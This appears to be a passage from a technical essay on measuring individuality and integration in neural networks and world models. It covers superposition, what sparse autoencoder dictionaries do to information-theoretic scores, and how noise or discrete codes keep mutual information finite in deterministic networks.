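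So far the network has only stored features, but networks can also share neurons between features when they compute something from them, so the neurons doing the computing may not be good parts either. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than the output features it computes. In an early example, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. Separate circuits would need two ReLU neurons per feature, but with sparse inputs the network shared neurons between features.

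Computing features requires more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues review results showing that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m, provided that only a few are active at once. The limit is much lower when a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to compute any choice from a large family of pairwise ANDs. Such a network can have at most on the order of m²/log m outputs, which is still many more than one per neuron if the network is wide.

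Showing that training produces such computation has been harder. In a 2025 experiment, a network with 50 hidden neurons learned to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features, and its error was lower than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. According to Shi and colleagues, later researchers found that the target accidentally included a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixture.

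*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a more convincing case. With the usual squared error, the network again computed half of the features and ignored the others. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network computed all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. If we split the 50 neurons randomly into two halves, a feature that uses six neurons has about a 2% chance of having all six in the same half.

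### How far this applies to trained language models

Toy models cannot show how common superposition is in large networks. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, but Shi and colleagues point out that superposition is not the only possible cause. A rotation of perpendicular features has the same effect, and random initialisation can assign several features to one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Researchers have not measured how much each cause contributes.

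In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for over 100 features in seven language models, using probes that could read only a few neurons. In early layers, features such as the phrase "social security" depended on combinations of polysemantic neurons. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code.

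More recent results are more favorable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. They measured the neurons directly after the nonlinearity, where the axes have meaning. Using the layer's outputs instead required circuits about 100 times larger.

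Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, which are networks that imitate a layer using a large dictionary of sparse features. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron typically accounted for about half of all feature activations, and more in some models. Such features were much rarer in early layers. The transcoder feature selected for a specific two-word phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

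Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly harder across their full range. This matters because an information measure uses the full range, and a neuron with one clear meaning when highly active may still mix several features the rest of the time.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference between features from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. Some of the dependence between neurons may therefore reflect real relationships, but we cannot determine how much from a score computed from neurons.

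Small groups of neurons sometimes do work as units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group of six neurons makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing this group usually disrupted the prediction. Removing all but four of the other neurons in the same six layers mostly left the prediction intact. Those four rank among the most influential neurons in their layers on more than 20% of prompts.

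Across new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The true share could be higher, because the method can miss groups. For example, each run of the grouping algorithm assigns every neuron to a single group, and Shilov and colleagues warn that this can separate neurons that work together, because one neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Cutting a network into two groups of neurons has the same limitation.

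## Sparse autoencoder features as the parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives each feature its own variable, even when superposition packs more features into a layer than it has dimensions. If its features matched the ones the network uses, the red and blue lights that shared two neurons would become four parts, and a cut could separate the colours. Most SAE features are off most of the time, so we can treat each one as a cell with two states. But the features an SAE finds, and any scores we calculate from them, depend on its size, training method and random seed.

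### From activations to scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network and record its activation x at one layer, at many time steps.
2. Train an encoder to turn x into a longer list of feature values, z = ReLU(Wx + c), and a decoder to reconstruct x from them, x̂ = Dz + b. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and D as a whole is the dictionary.
3. Run the trained encoder on new recordings to get z at each time step. Either keep the values or note only whether each feature is on.
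4. Choose a candidate or a cut, and calculate A*, nC, whole-minus-sum or another measure with the features as parts.

Training has to keep most of z at zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two ways to do this. One is to add a penalty to the reconstruction error and minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where a larger λ turns more features off. The other is the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values in z, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. For a video model with 1,024-dimensional activations, Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features and k = 32.

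If we record only whether each feature is on or off, we again have finitely many states, but we discard the magnitudes, which may hold much of the information. Keeping the magnitudes gives us awkward variables that are exactly zero most of the time and continuous otherwise.

Sparsity also limits the scores. When 32 of 16,384 features are on at a time, the average feature is on 0.2% of the time and has an entropy of 0.02 bits. Its A* can't exceed 0.02 bits even if it predicts itself perfectly, while a feature that is on half the time can reach 1 bit. Dividing each A* by the feature's entropy gives a fairer comparison.

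### Dependence that the method creates

The TopK rule makes features statistically dependent because only k of them can be on at once. Suppose a dictionary has three features, k = 1, and exactly one feature is on at a time, each equally often. Each feature then has an entropy of 0.92 bits, and the three entropies add up to 2.75 bits. The joint entropy is only log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the total correlation is 1.17 bits, even though nothing in the network links the features.

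If k of m features are on and every combination is equally likely, the total correlation is about

½ log₂(2πk(1 − k/m)).

For k = 32 and large m, this is 3.8 bits. If the features are equally frequent, no data can give a lower value, because joint entropy is highest when all combinations are equally likely. If we split the dictionary into equal halves, the mutual information between them is still 3.5 bits, because the number of active features in one half determines the number in the other.

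The effect on individuality is more drastic. When exactly k features are on, the rest of the dictionary determines whether any given feature is on. Knowing whether a single feature is on therefore adds nothing to a prediction that already uses its environment, so the feature's colonial individuality, A, is zero whatever the network does.

TopK can also make a closed individual look as if its environment controls it. Suppose a network holds two independent bits, where a never changes and b switches at every step. A dictionary with k = 1 has a feature for each bit and a weak third feature for the background. The feature for b is the strongest, so the feature for a can be on only when b is 0. In bits, the scores are:

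| Candidate | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The feature for a | 0.12 | 0 | 0.19 |

Other training methods let the number of active features vary between tokens. With the sparsity penalty, any number can be active. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature values across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token.

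However, the strict rule may find better features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and three other types of SAE recovered 7–9%, and all four missed nearly all the rare features. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the parts are right.

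### Incomplete dictionaries and composite features

A dictionary would be an ideal list of parts if it contained every feature once and none could be divided further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions on SAEs of different sizes, including eight for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 features.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Others improved it, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. The paper also tested whether features were indivisible by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. Many features turned out to be combinations. For example, a feature for Einstein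 split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Rewarding sparsity leads to combined features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that two are on for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, so that only one has to be on.

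Measured integration differs between the two dictionaries. Suppose colour and shape are independent and all nine combinations are equally likely. With six features, the total correlation is 2.34 bits, half among the colours and half among the shapes, and the mutual information across a cut between colours and shapes is zero. With nine features, the total correlation is only 1.36 bits, but the system appears to be one integrated whole because no cut separates colour from shape. The weakest cut splits off a single feature, and the mutual information across it is 0.50 bits.

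Duplicate features also change the totals. If a feature is active 10% of the time, adding an exact copy raises the total correlation by 0.47 bits, the feature's entire entropy. Splitting the feature into two more specific ones that are each active half as often, and never at the same time, adds less than 0.01 bits if the original was independent of everything else. For rare features, splitting therefore distorts the total much less than duplication does, although it still changes the number of parts and the possible cuts.

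### Different runs, different parts

Even at a fixed size, the dictionary an SAE learns depends on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one and counted a match as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On the language model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,000 features shared 42%.

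Training more SAEs did not remove the differences. In a comparison of nine, about 35% of each SAE's features had no match in any of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and TopK SAEs overlapped less than those trained with a sparsity penalty. TopK's lower overlap complicates the case for using it, since it did best at recovering known features. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret, so we can't identify unreliable features just by checking whether they make sense.

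In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to find out which features recur across runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the dictionaries were half the size and a match required only similar decoder directions. The unstable features were active less often and usually responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

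Keeping only the stable features would remove much of the instability and worsen the reconstruction only slightly. But it could also discard features that matter little on average and are still important to a particular individual. An entity that rarely appears in the training data may depend on the kind of rare feature that SAEs learn inconsistently.

Features that are on for a large share of tokens cause a different problem. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are on for more than 10% of tokens. When they removed the subspace that these features span and trained a new SAE, almost no such features appeared, so the features reflect something in the activations rather than a quirk of training. Most of those that are on for more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with opposite directions, which the SAE uses to represent the positive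 and negative halves of one line.

The two features in such a pair depend on each other by construction, so they should count as one part. If each is on 30% of the time and they are never on together, their mutual information is 0.19 bits. If exactly one is on at any time, and each is on half the time, their mutual information is 1 bit.

Some of these features also change meaning. Sun and colleagues found pairs in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that seem to track whichever topic is active. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. They artificially strengthened one feature in a pair and asked an AI judge which of the two the resulting text matched. For the pairs that responded most reliably, the judge's answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when its examples came from the same context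 and in 53–80% when they came from other contexts. A cell that is on at two different times may therefore represent two different things, which would make persistent activity poor evidence of a persistent individual.

### Subspaces as parts

The unstable features point in different directions in different runs, but together they span similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that each SAE may learn different axes for the same subspace, which suggests using parts larger than single features. In an artificial test with known features confined to a few dimensions, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual directions.

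If a whole subspace is one part, the choice of axes within it no longer matters. Some features also seem to need several dimensions. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features for the days of the week, whose reconstructions form a circle. The total correlation is 1.33 bits if the days are treated as seven on/off features with exactly one on at a time, and zero if they are treated as a single part.

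*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) provides a more relevant example. It describes an attempt to change the direction in which a video world model represents an object as moving. The average error was 83 degrees before any change, more than 50 degrees after changing the activation along one to five perpendicular directions, and 12 degrees after changing it along about 20. A subspace of about 20 dimensions would therefore be a better choice of part for an object's motion than a single direction.

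Evidence from real networks is not yet enough to draw the boundaries between subspaces. In GPT-2, the unstable features span a space whose effective dimension is about 60% of the stream's total. This space is far too large to be one part, and its size makes some agreement between runs inevitable, since even a random subspace that large would capture about 60% of the variance of random directions. Researchers still have to decide how to group the features, which is another choice that affects the result.

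Subspaces can also overlap. Suppose two independent Gaussian features with equal variance lie along directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3. If we measure each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, we also pick up some of the other feature, and the two measurements have 0.26 bits of mutual information. We can reduce this shared information by defining each part's state as the sum of the contributions from its group of SAE features (their values times their directions). This relies on the encoder to separate the overlapping features, but different runs need to agree only on the sum.

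### Random networks and random dictionaries

An SAE can find features even in a language model whose weights have been replaced with random numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that, in many settings, SAEs trained on such models reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on normal models, and an AI system could describe the features about as accurately.

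One possible explanation is that text is already a sparse mixture of features, which a random network largely preserves. However, features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, which suggests that they became more abstract, while those in random models continued to respond to one or a few specific tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but kept the dictionary's feature directions close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary matches the network's own parts.

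The problem may be smaller for world models. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. They point out that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in text, are not necessarily rare, so a random network can't simply pass on sparse structure from its input.

The links between features may also be more informative than the features themselves. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how much each of a layer's output features changes when each input feature changes. Far fewer of these links mattered in trained networks than in random ones. This is encouraging for measures of integration, which depend on how parts affect one another over time. It also suggests calculating the same score, as a control, for a random copy of the network with an SAE trained on that copy.

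### The dynamical gap

An SAE divides each activation into a reconstruction and an error, xₜ = x̂ₜ + eₜ. The network computes its next state from all of xₜ, so the next features depend on the error as well as on the current features. The features alone therefore need not form a closed system, even if the latent state does. The error can be large. Tjitrahardja's SAE left 29% of the variance in the video model's activations unexplained.

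In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error, so the error is not just noise and matters more than noise would. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages of text poorly. When they replaced language models' activations with SAE reconstructions, each part of the error, predictable and unpredictable, made the models' predictions worse in proportion to its size, so the models use the information in both.

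Missing information can create an apparent influence between features. Suppose the error contains a fair bit that never changes, and at each step two features copy this bit independently, each with a 10% chance of getting it wrong. The features have no effect on each other. But the current value of one helps to predict the next value of the other, because both provide evidence about the missing bit. With one feature as the candidate and the other as its environment, nC is 0.09 bits. If we recorded the missing bit and counted it as part of the environment, nC would rise to 0.21 bits, but all of that would come from the bit, and the other feature would add nothing. (Unrecorded variables can distort Φ too.)

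Luo and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in language models. Standard SAEs encode each token separately. When Luo and colleagues added a contribution from the features active a few tokens earlier, the SAE reconstructed the current activation better. The improvement disappeared when they took the earlier features from unrelated documents. The earlier features had therefore provided information that the current ones lacked, so the features' history matters as well as their present state. How long a feature's effect lasted varied widely between features.

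To represent this memory, they built an SAE in which each feature j has a slowly changing state h as well as its current activation a:

hₜ = λⱼhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λⱼ)aₜ.

Training sets λⱼ separately for each feature. Most features had short memories, and a few had long ones that tracked context such as the subject of the text. The formula itself makes these slow features persist, which can make them look like good candidates for individuals. If a were pure Gaussian noise and λⱼ were 0.9, h would still have an A* of 1.2 bits. A measurement of individuality should therefore use a instead of h, or subtract the score that noise would get.

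We can close the gap by treating the error as one more part, although it has as many dimensions as the original activation. We can also replace the latent state with its reconstruction at every step while the model runs on its own predictions. The features then determine everything that follows, apart from actions and the model's random samples, but we would be measuring a modified model that may behave differently from the original.

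nC depends on the candidate and the full state, so it is better to take only the candidate from the dictionary and use the whole activation in place of the other features. Missing, duplicated and combined features elsewhere in the dictionary then don't affect nC. If the model is deterministic and we count its actions as part of the state, the full state determines the candidate's next value, so nC is H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ), which is easy to calculate for a single on/off feature. This approach doesn't work for integration, because measures of integration require parts on both sides of a cut.

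### Video models, robots and cars

Researchers have trained SAEs on several kinds of models that predict or act in a physical world. Tjitrahardja studied one of the closest to a world model, V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting its own representations of hidden parts of a video. The SAE processed 5,000 clips, half of which showed a person changing the state of an object, for example by altering its shape. A linear classifier identified the clips with a change slightly better from the SAE features than from the original activations. But this was a single test, and the features gave the classifier 16 times as many inputs as the activations did.

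Tjitrahardja looked at the ten features that rose most around the time the change began. Five had a recognisable pattern, such as a hand moving an object or shifting its grip on it. Each description is based on five clips. The time when a feature peaked correlated only weakly with the time of the change (at most 0.15), so these features respond to hands and objects in general rather than marking the event itself.

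The number of parts also grows quickly in this study. V-JEPA 2 divides each pair of frames into 256 patches and keeps a vector for each patch. With 16,384 possible features per patch, there are about 4.2 million parts at each time step. A hand that crosses the image turns on the same feature at one patch after another, like a glider moving across a grid. Tjitrahardja kept only the highest value of each feature across all patches, which makes tracking the hand unnecessary but would merge two hands into one.

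In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) come closer to measuring persistence. They compared robot controllers that choose actions directly from images and instructions with world-action models, which also learn to predict what will happen. They treated each SAE feature as on or off and calculated the probability that a feature that is on now will also be on several steps later. They combined this with other statistics to classify features as memorised, reactive or predictive. Models that first predict the future and then choose an action had the clearest predictive features.

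Their persistence score is at its maximum for a feature that is always on, but A* is zero for such a feature because its state is never uncertain. Their classifier learned the three categories from a sample of features the researchers had labelled by hand, so the results partly reflect the researchers' judgement.

Other work on robots and cars shows that the method is practical and that its features can affect behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes more than 520 TopK SAEs for five robot models. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained SAEs on the layer that driving models use to score possible routes. Suppressing features associated with mistakes made the models better at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. Because these features influence decisions, they are more credible as parts than features that only correlate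 with something visible. However, Motzkus and Bernhard examined how features affect a single decision, not how they affect one another over time.

### Sparsity inside the world model

Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *LpWM*, trained a world model whose latent state is sparse from the start, instead of adding an SAE afterwards. Its encoder and predictor both end in a ReLU, so many coordinates are exactly zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus a term that pushes the latent states towards a distribution in which every coordinate is drawn independently. Typically 30% to 65% of the coordinates are nonzero, so the states are much less sparse than those of most SAEs.

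Kuang and colleagues tested the model in a two-dimensional world divided into zones, each with a different force acting on the agent. The pattern of active coordinates alone identified the zone with 94–99% accuracy, but the magnitudes were better at predicting the agent's exact position. The pattern changed at the borders even when all the zones looked the same, so the model had learned about the zones from the agent's movements. Reducing each latent coordinate to on or off would therefore preserve information about the current law of motion but lose much of the detail about where the agent is.

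Sparsity alone produced a less clear division in a simulation of a robot arm moving a cube. Changes in the pattern of active coordinates correlated at 0.87 with the arm's movement but only 0.05 with contact between the gripper and the cube. Kuang and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the pattern between consecutive frames. As they strengthened it, the correlation with contact rose to 0.61 and the correlation with the cube's movement to 0.80. The penalty increases persistence by design, but unlike the memory in Luo and colleagues' SAE, this persistence belongs to the world model, which uses these latent states to plan.

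This design solves some of the problems of using an SAE. It has no reconstruction error because the coordinates are the model's own latent state. The number of active coordinates can vary, and the ReLU gives the axes a special status. World models with vector-quantised codes go further by making the latent state discrete.

But the training objective pushes the coordinates towards independence at each moment, so a low total correlation is a result of the training method and gives us little evidence about the world. We have to look for any integration in how the coordinates influence one another over time. The objective also doesn't prevent the model from using one coordinate for several features. The zones aren't individuals, because they are laws of motion that apply in certain places, and an individual would have to carry its own information forward as it moved between them.

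### Features that are useful without being unique

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as a practical way to find concepts that researchers hadn't thought of, such as the properties of headlines that predict how many people will click on them. An SAE produces a list of possible concepts to search, whereas simpler methods need someone to name the concept first. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs often do worse than these methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. In one comparison of 113 detection tasks, a classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used the original activations.

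Paulo and Belrose also recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide the activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Looking for unknown individuals in a world model is the kind of search Peng and colleagues have in mind. We can find a good candidate in a dictionary even if the dictionary isn't unique. We can then calculate the candidate's A* and nC using the full activation, change the candidate to see what happens, and check whether SAEs trained from other seeds find the same subspace.

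This defence works less well for integration scores, because they are defined in terms of the parts. The weakest cut is 0 bits with the dictionary of six colours and shapes, and 0.50 bits with the dictionary of nine combinations. Both values are correct for their own lists of parts, so neither describes only the network. Calculating the score for several seeds, dictionary sizes and values of k would at least show how much it depends on the dictionary.

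## Infinite information in deterministic networks, and how noise or discrete codes remove it

Even after we choose the parts, the measures may have no finite value. If the parts hold real numbers and the network computes each state from the previous one without randomness, the information between successive states is usually infinite. We can make it finite by adding noise or by converting the states to discrete codes, but either choice affects the scores.

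### Why the information is infinite

Suppose a state Xₜ has d real-valued dimensions and the network computes the next state as Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ), where f is smooth and invertible. In terms of differential entropy,

I(Xₜ;Xₜ₊₁) = h(Xₜ₊₁) − h(Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ).

The first term is finite. The second is the uncertainty that remains about Xₜ₊₁ once we know Xₜ exactly. Differential entropy falls by one bit each time the range of possible values halves. In a deterministic network, that range shrinks to a single point, so the second term is −∞ and the information is +∞.

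A deterministic function can carry infinite information about its input even if it isn't invertible. *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) proves that the information is finite only if the function's output takes countably many values and has finite entropy. A ReLU unit that is zero half the time still carries infinite information, because its positive values fill a continuous range.

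A* is therefore infinite for a candidate that determines its own next state. If the candidate also depends on its environment, A* is usually finite but nC is infinite. The candidate's present state leaves a continuous range of possible next values, and the environment's state narrows this range to a single point. Even a very weak influence has this effect, so nC can't distinguish weak influences from strong ones. Whole-minus-sum may be undefined. For two separate real numbers that never change, it is ∞ − ∞ − ∞, although it was 0 for two unchanging bits.

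### How binning hides the problem

Binning replaces these infinities with finite values that depend on the bin width. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 has a differential entropy of 2.05 bits. If the variable never changes, bins of width 0.5 give it an A* of about 3.05 bits, and ten such variables have 30.5 bits. With bins of width 0.25, the ten have 40.5 bits, and each further halving adds 10 bits, one per variable.

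The increase is smaller if the states lie on a surface with fewer than ten dimensions. If the network itself is noisy, the increase stops once the bins are much narrower than the noise. Limited data also stops it, because N samples can occupy at most N bins. With a million samples, the estimate levels off at log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits, which is easy to mistake for convergence to a true value.

### The dispute over the information plane

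A dispute about how networks learn showed how misleading binned estimates can be. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer of a network on an "information plane", whose axes are the layer's information about the input and its information about the correct label. They reported that during training the layers first gained information about the label and then slowly lost information about the input. The second phase, called compression, seemed to explain why networks perform so well on new examples.

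Their network had tanh units and 4,096 possible inputs, and they sorted each unit's activation into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment and got the same result, but the compression disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU.

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a single unit, tanh(wx), whose input x is Gaussian. When the weight w is small, the activations stay near zero and fall into a few bins. As w grows during training, they spread over more bins and the binned information rises. When w is very large, nearly all activations are close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins, so the binned information drops to about 1 bit. The true information is infinite for any nonzero w, because tanh(wx) determines x exactly.

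The expanded journal version, by Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), shows that the choice of bins alone can make compression appear or disappear. With narrower bins near −1 and 1, the same tanh network showed no compression in most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers stayed at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, because each of the 4,096 inputs produced a different pattern of activations.

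Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made noise part of the network by adding independent Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, during training and afterwards. The information is then finite and measures how well a layer distinguishes its inputs despite the noise.

With noise of standard deviation 0.005, the tanh network did compress. The activations for inputs of the same class moved together until the noise made them hard to tell apart. When a constraint on the weights prevented these tight clusters from forming, the compression disappeared and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. The entropy of the binned activations also tracked the clustering, so Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had measured clustering.

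Doubling the noise to 0.01 left only very mild compression, although the clusters still formed. The noise already made points within a cluster indistinguishable before the cluster tightened, so the tightening lost no further information. The direction of a trend can therefore depend on the noise level.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews 20 studies. Nine gave an inconsistent picture of compression, and five found none. Geiger concludes that estimates based on bins or added noise mostly describe geometry, such as how far apart the activations are, and that the width of the noise has much the same effect as the size of the bins. According to *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023), additive noise gives a geometric picture even when the noise is part of the network itself.

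In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem by training 375 networks with binary activations, for which the information is finite. In a large majority of the experiments, information about the input fell by at least 25% from its maximum, but this compression didn't consistently go with better performance on new data. In the examples they describe in detail, the information was highest at the start of training, whereas binned estimates for real-valued networks start low. This is because small random weights produce random binary patterns in a binary network, but in a real-valued network they produce small activations that fall into the same few bins.

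The same problem affects measures of integration and individuality. A binned score can change during training because the activations have grown or formed clusters, even if the parts influence one another exactly as before.

### Adding noise

Adding noise makes the resolution explicit. If a Gaussian variable has standard deviation s and we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noisy value has variance s² + σ². Once we know the original value, only the σ² remains, so the information is

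I = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²).

For s = 1, this is ½ log₂ 101 = 3.33 bits when σ = 0.1 and 6.64 bits when σ = 0.01. Halving σ adds about one bit, as does halving the bin width.

We also have to decide where to add the noise. For a variable that keeps its value from one step to the next, adding noise of 0.1 to our record of the next state gives the 3.33 bits above. Adding the same noise to our records of both the current and next states gives 2.83 bits. We could also inject the noise into the running model, as Goldfeld and colleagues did. In a recurrent model, though, that noise would build up from step to step and could lead the model into states it wouldn't otherwise visit.

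Adding noise only to our records of a network's activations can make information seem to increase from one layer to the next. Saxe and colleagues describe a linear network in which one layer divides a value by c and the next multiplies it by c, so c doesn't affect the output. Suppose c = 10, the original value has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1. After the first layer, the value's standard deviation is 0.1, and its noisy record carries 0.5 bits about the original value. After the second, the standard deviation is 1 again, and the record carries 3.33 bits. If the noise were in the network itself, the second layer would amplify the first layer's noise along with the value, and the record there would also carry only about 0.5 bits.

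This means rescaling a variable changes its noisy score, although it doesn't change the true mutual information. Making the noise proportional to each variable's standard deviation solves this, but the result then changes if we rotate the axes. With noise of equal size in every direction, rotation doesn't change the result, but rescaling does. If we give the noise the same covariance matrix as the whole state, up to a constant factor, neither rotation nor rescaling changes the result. However, a direction in which the state barely varies then counts as much as one in which it varies a lot.

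We can set the noise level by how much noise the network tolerates. Goldfeld and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with different amounts of internal noise. On the validation images, the classifiers made an average of 50 errors without noise, 51 with σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2 and about 2,200 with σ = 0.5. The network apparently did not need differences much smaller than 0.1 for this task. We could test a world model in a similar way by increasing the noise in its latent state until its predictions got worse. However, a model trained without noise may rely on finer differences, and averaging over all predictions could hide the loss of a fine distinction that matters only for one rare entity.

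### Which comparisons survive a change of noise level

When the noise is low, a candidate that determines its own next state has an A* of about

D log₂(1/σ) + C,

where D is the number of dimensions it carries forward and C depends on how widely they vary. Four Gaussian candidates show what this means for comparisons. The values are in bits, with noise added to the record of the next state:

| Candidate | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.001 |
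|---|---|---|---|
| One unchanging variable, standard deviation 1 | 3.33 | 6.64 | 9.97 |
| One unchanging variable, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.35 | 5.64 | 8.97 |
| Three independent unchanging variables, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.50 | 9.99 | 19.93 |
| One variable with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between steps | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The first two candidates have the same number of dimensions, so the difference between them stays at about 1 bit. The third has more dimensions but varies less in each. It scores less than half as much as the first at σ = 0.1, overtakes it at about σ = 0.034, and scores twice as much at σ = 0.001. The fourth has its own randomness, so its score is finite without added noise and barely changes with σ.

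Comparisons between deterministic candidates are therefore reliable if the candidates have the same number of dimensions and the added noise is small compared with the variation in each. If they have different numbers of dimensions, very low noise always favours the candidate with more. When the model's own randomness is much larger than the added noise, the level of added noise hardly matters.

For integration, consider two independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and suppose the network rotates the pair by an angle θ at each step. With noise on the next state, whole-minus-sum is

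log₂(1 + sin²θ/σ²).

At θ = 0 the variables don't interact, and the score is 0 at every noise level. At 90° they swap values and one changes sign, and the score is 6.66 bits for σ = 0.1 and 13.29 bits for σ = 0.01. At 1° the score is 0.04 bits for σ = 0.1 and 2.02 bits for σ = 0.01. The three systems always rank in the same order, but whether the 1° rotation looks substantially integrated depends on the noise. Calculating the score at several noise levels shows whether a ranking is stable.

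### The categorical latents of Dreamer

A world model with discrete states doesn't need added noise to keep its information finite. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 represent the sampled part of the latent state, zₜ, with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. Each variable holds at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so zₜ holds at most 160 bits.

If a candidate consists of some of these variables, A*, A and nC are all finite, because none can exceed the entropy of the candidate's next state, which is at most 5 bits per variable. This is true even when the environment includes continuous variables.

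The memory mₜ is still a problem because it is a continuous, deterministic function of earlier codes and actions. If every episode starts with the same memory and the actions come from a finite list, the memory at step t has finitely many possible values, at most one for each history of codes and actions. But the codes alone allow up to 160t bits, or 16,000 bits after 100 steps. If different histories lead to different memories, the information between successive memories grows with the length of the history. With continuous actions, it can be infinite.

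In *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, Biehl and Kanai (2020) found this kind of unlimited growth in the NTIC of a much simpler memory, which only counts how often each outcome has occurred. They calculated the NTIC from the full history of outcomes.

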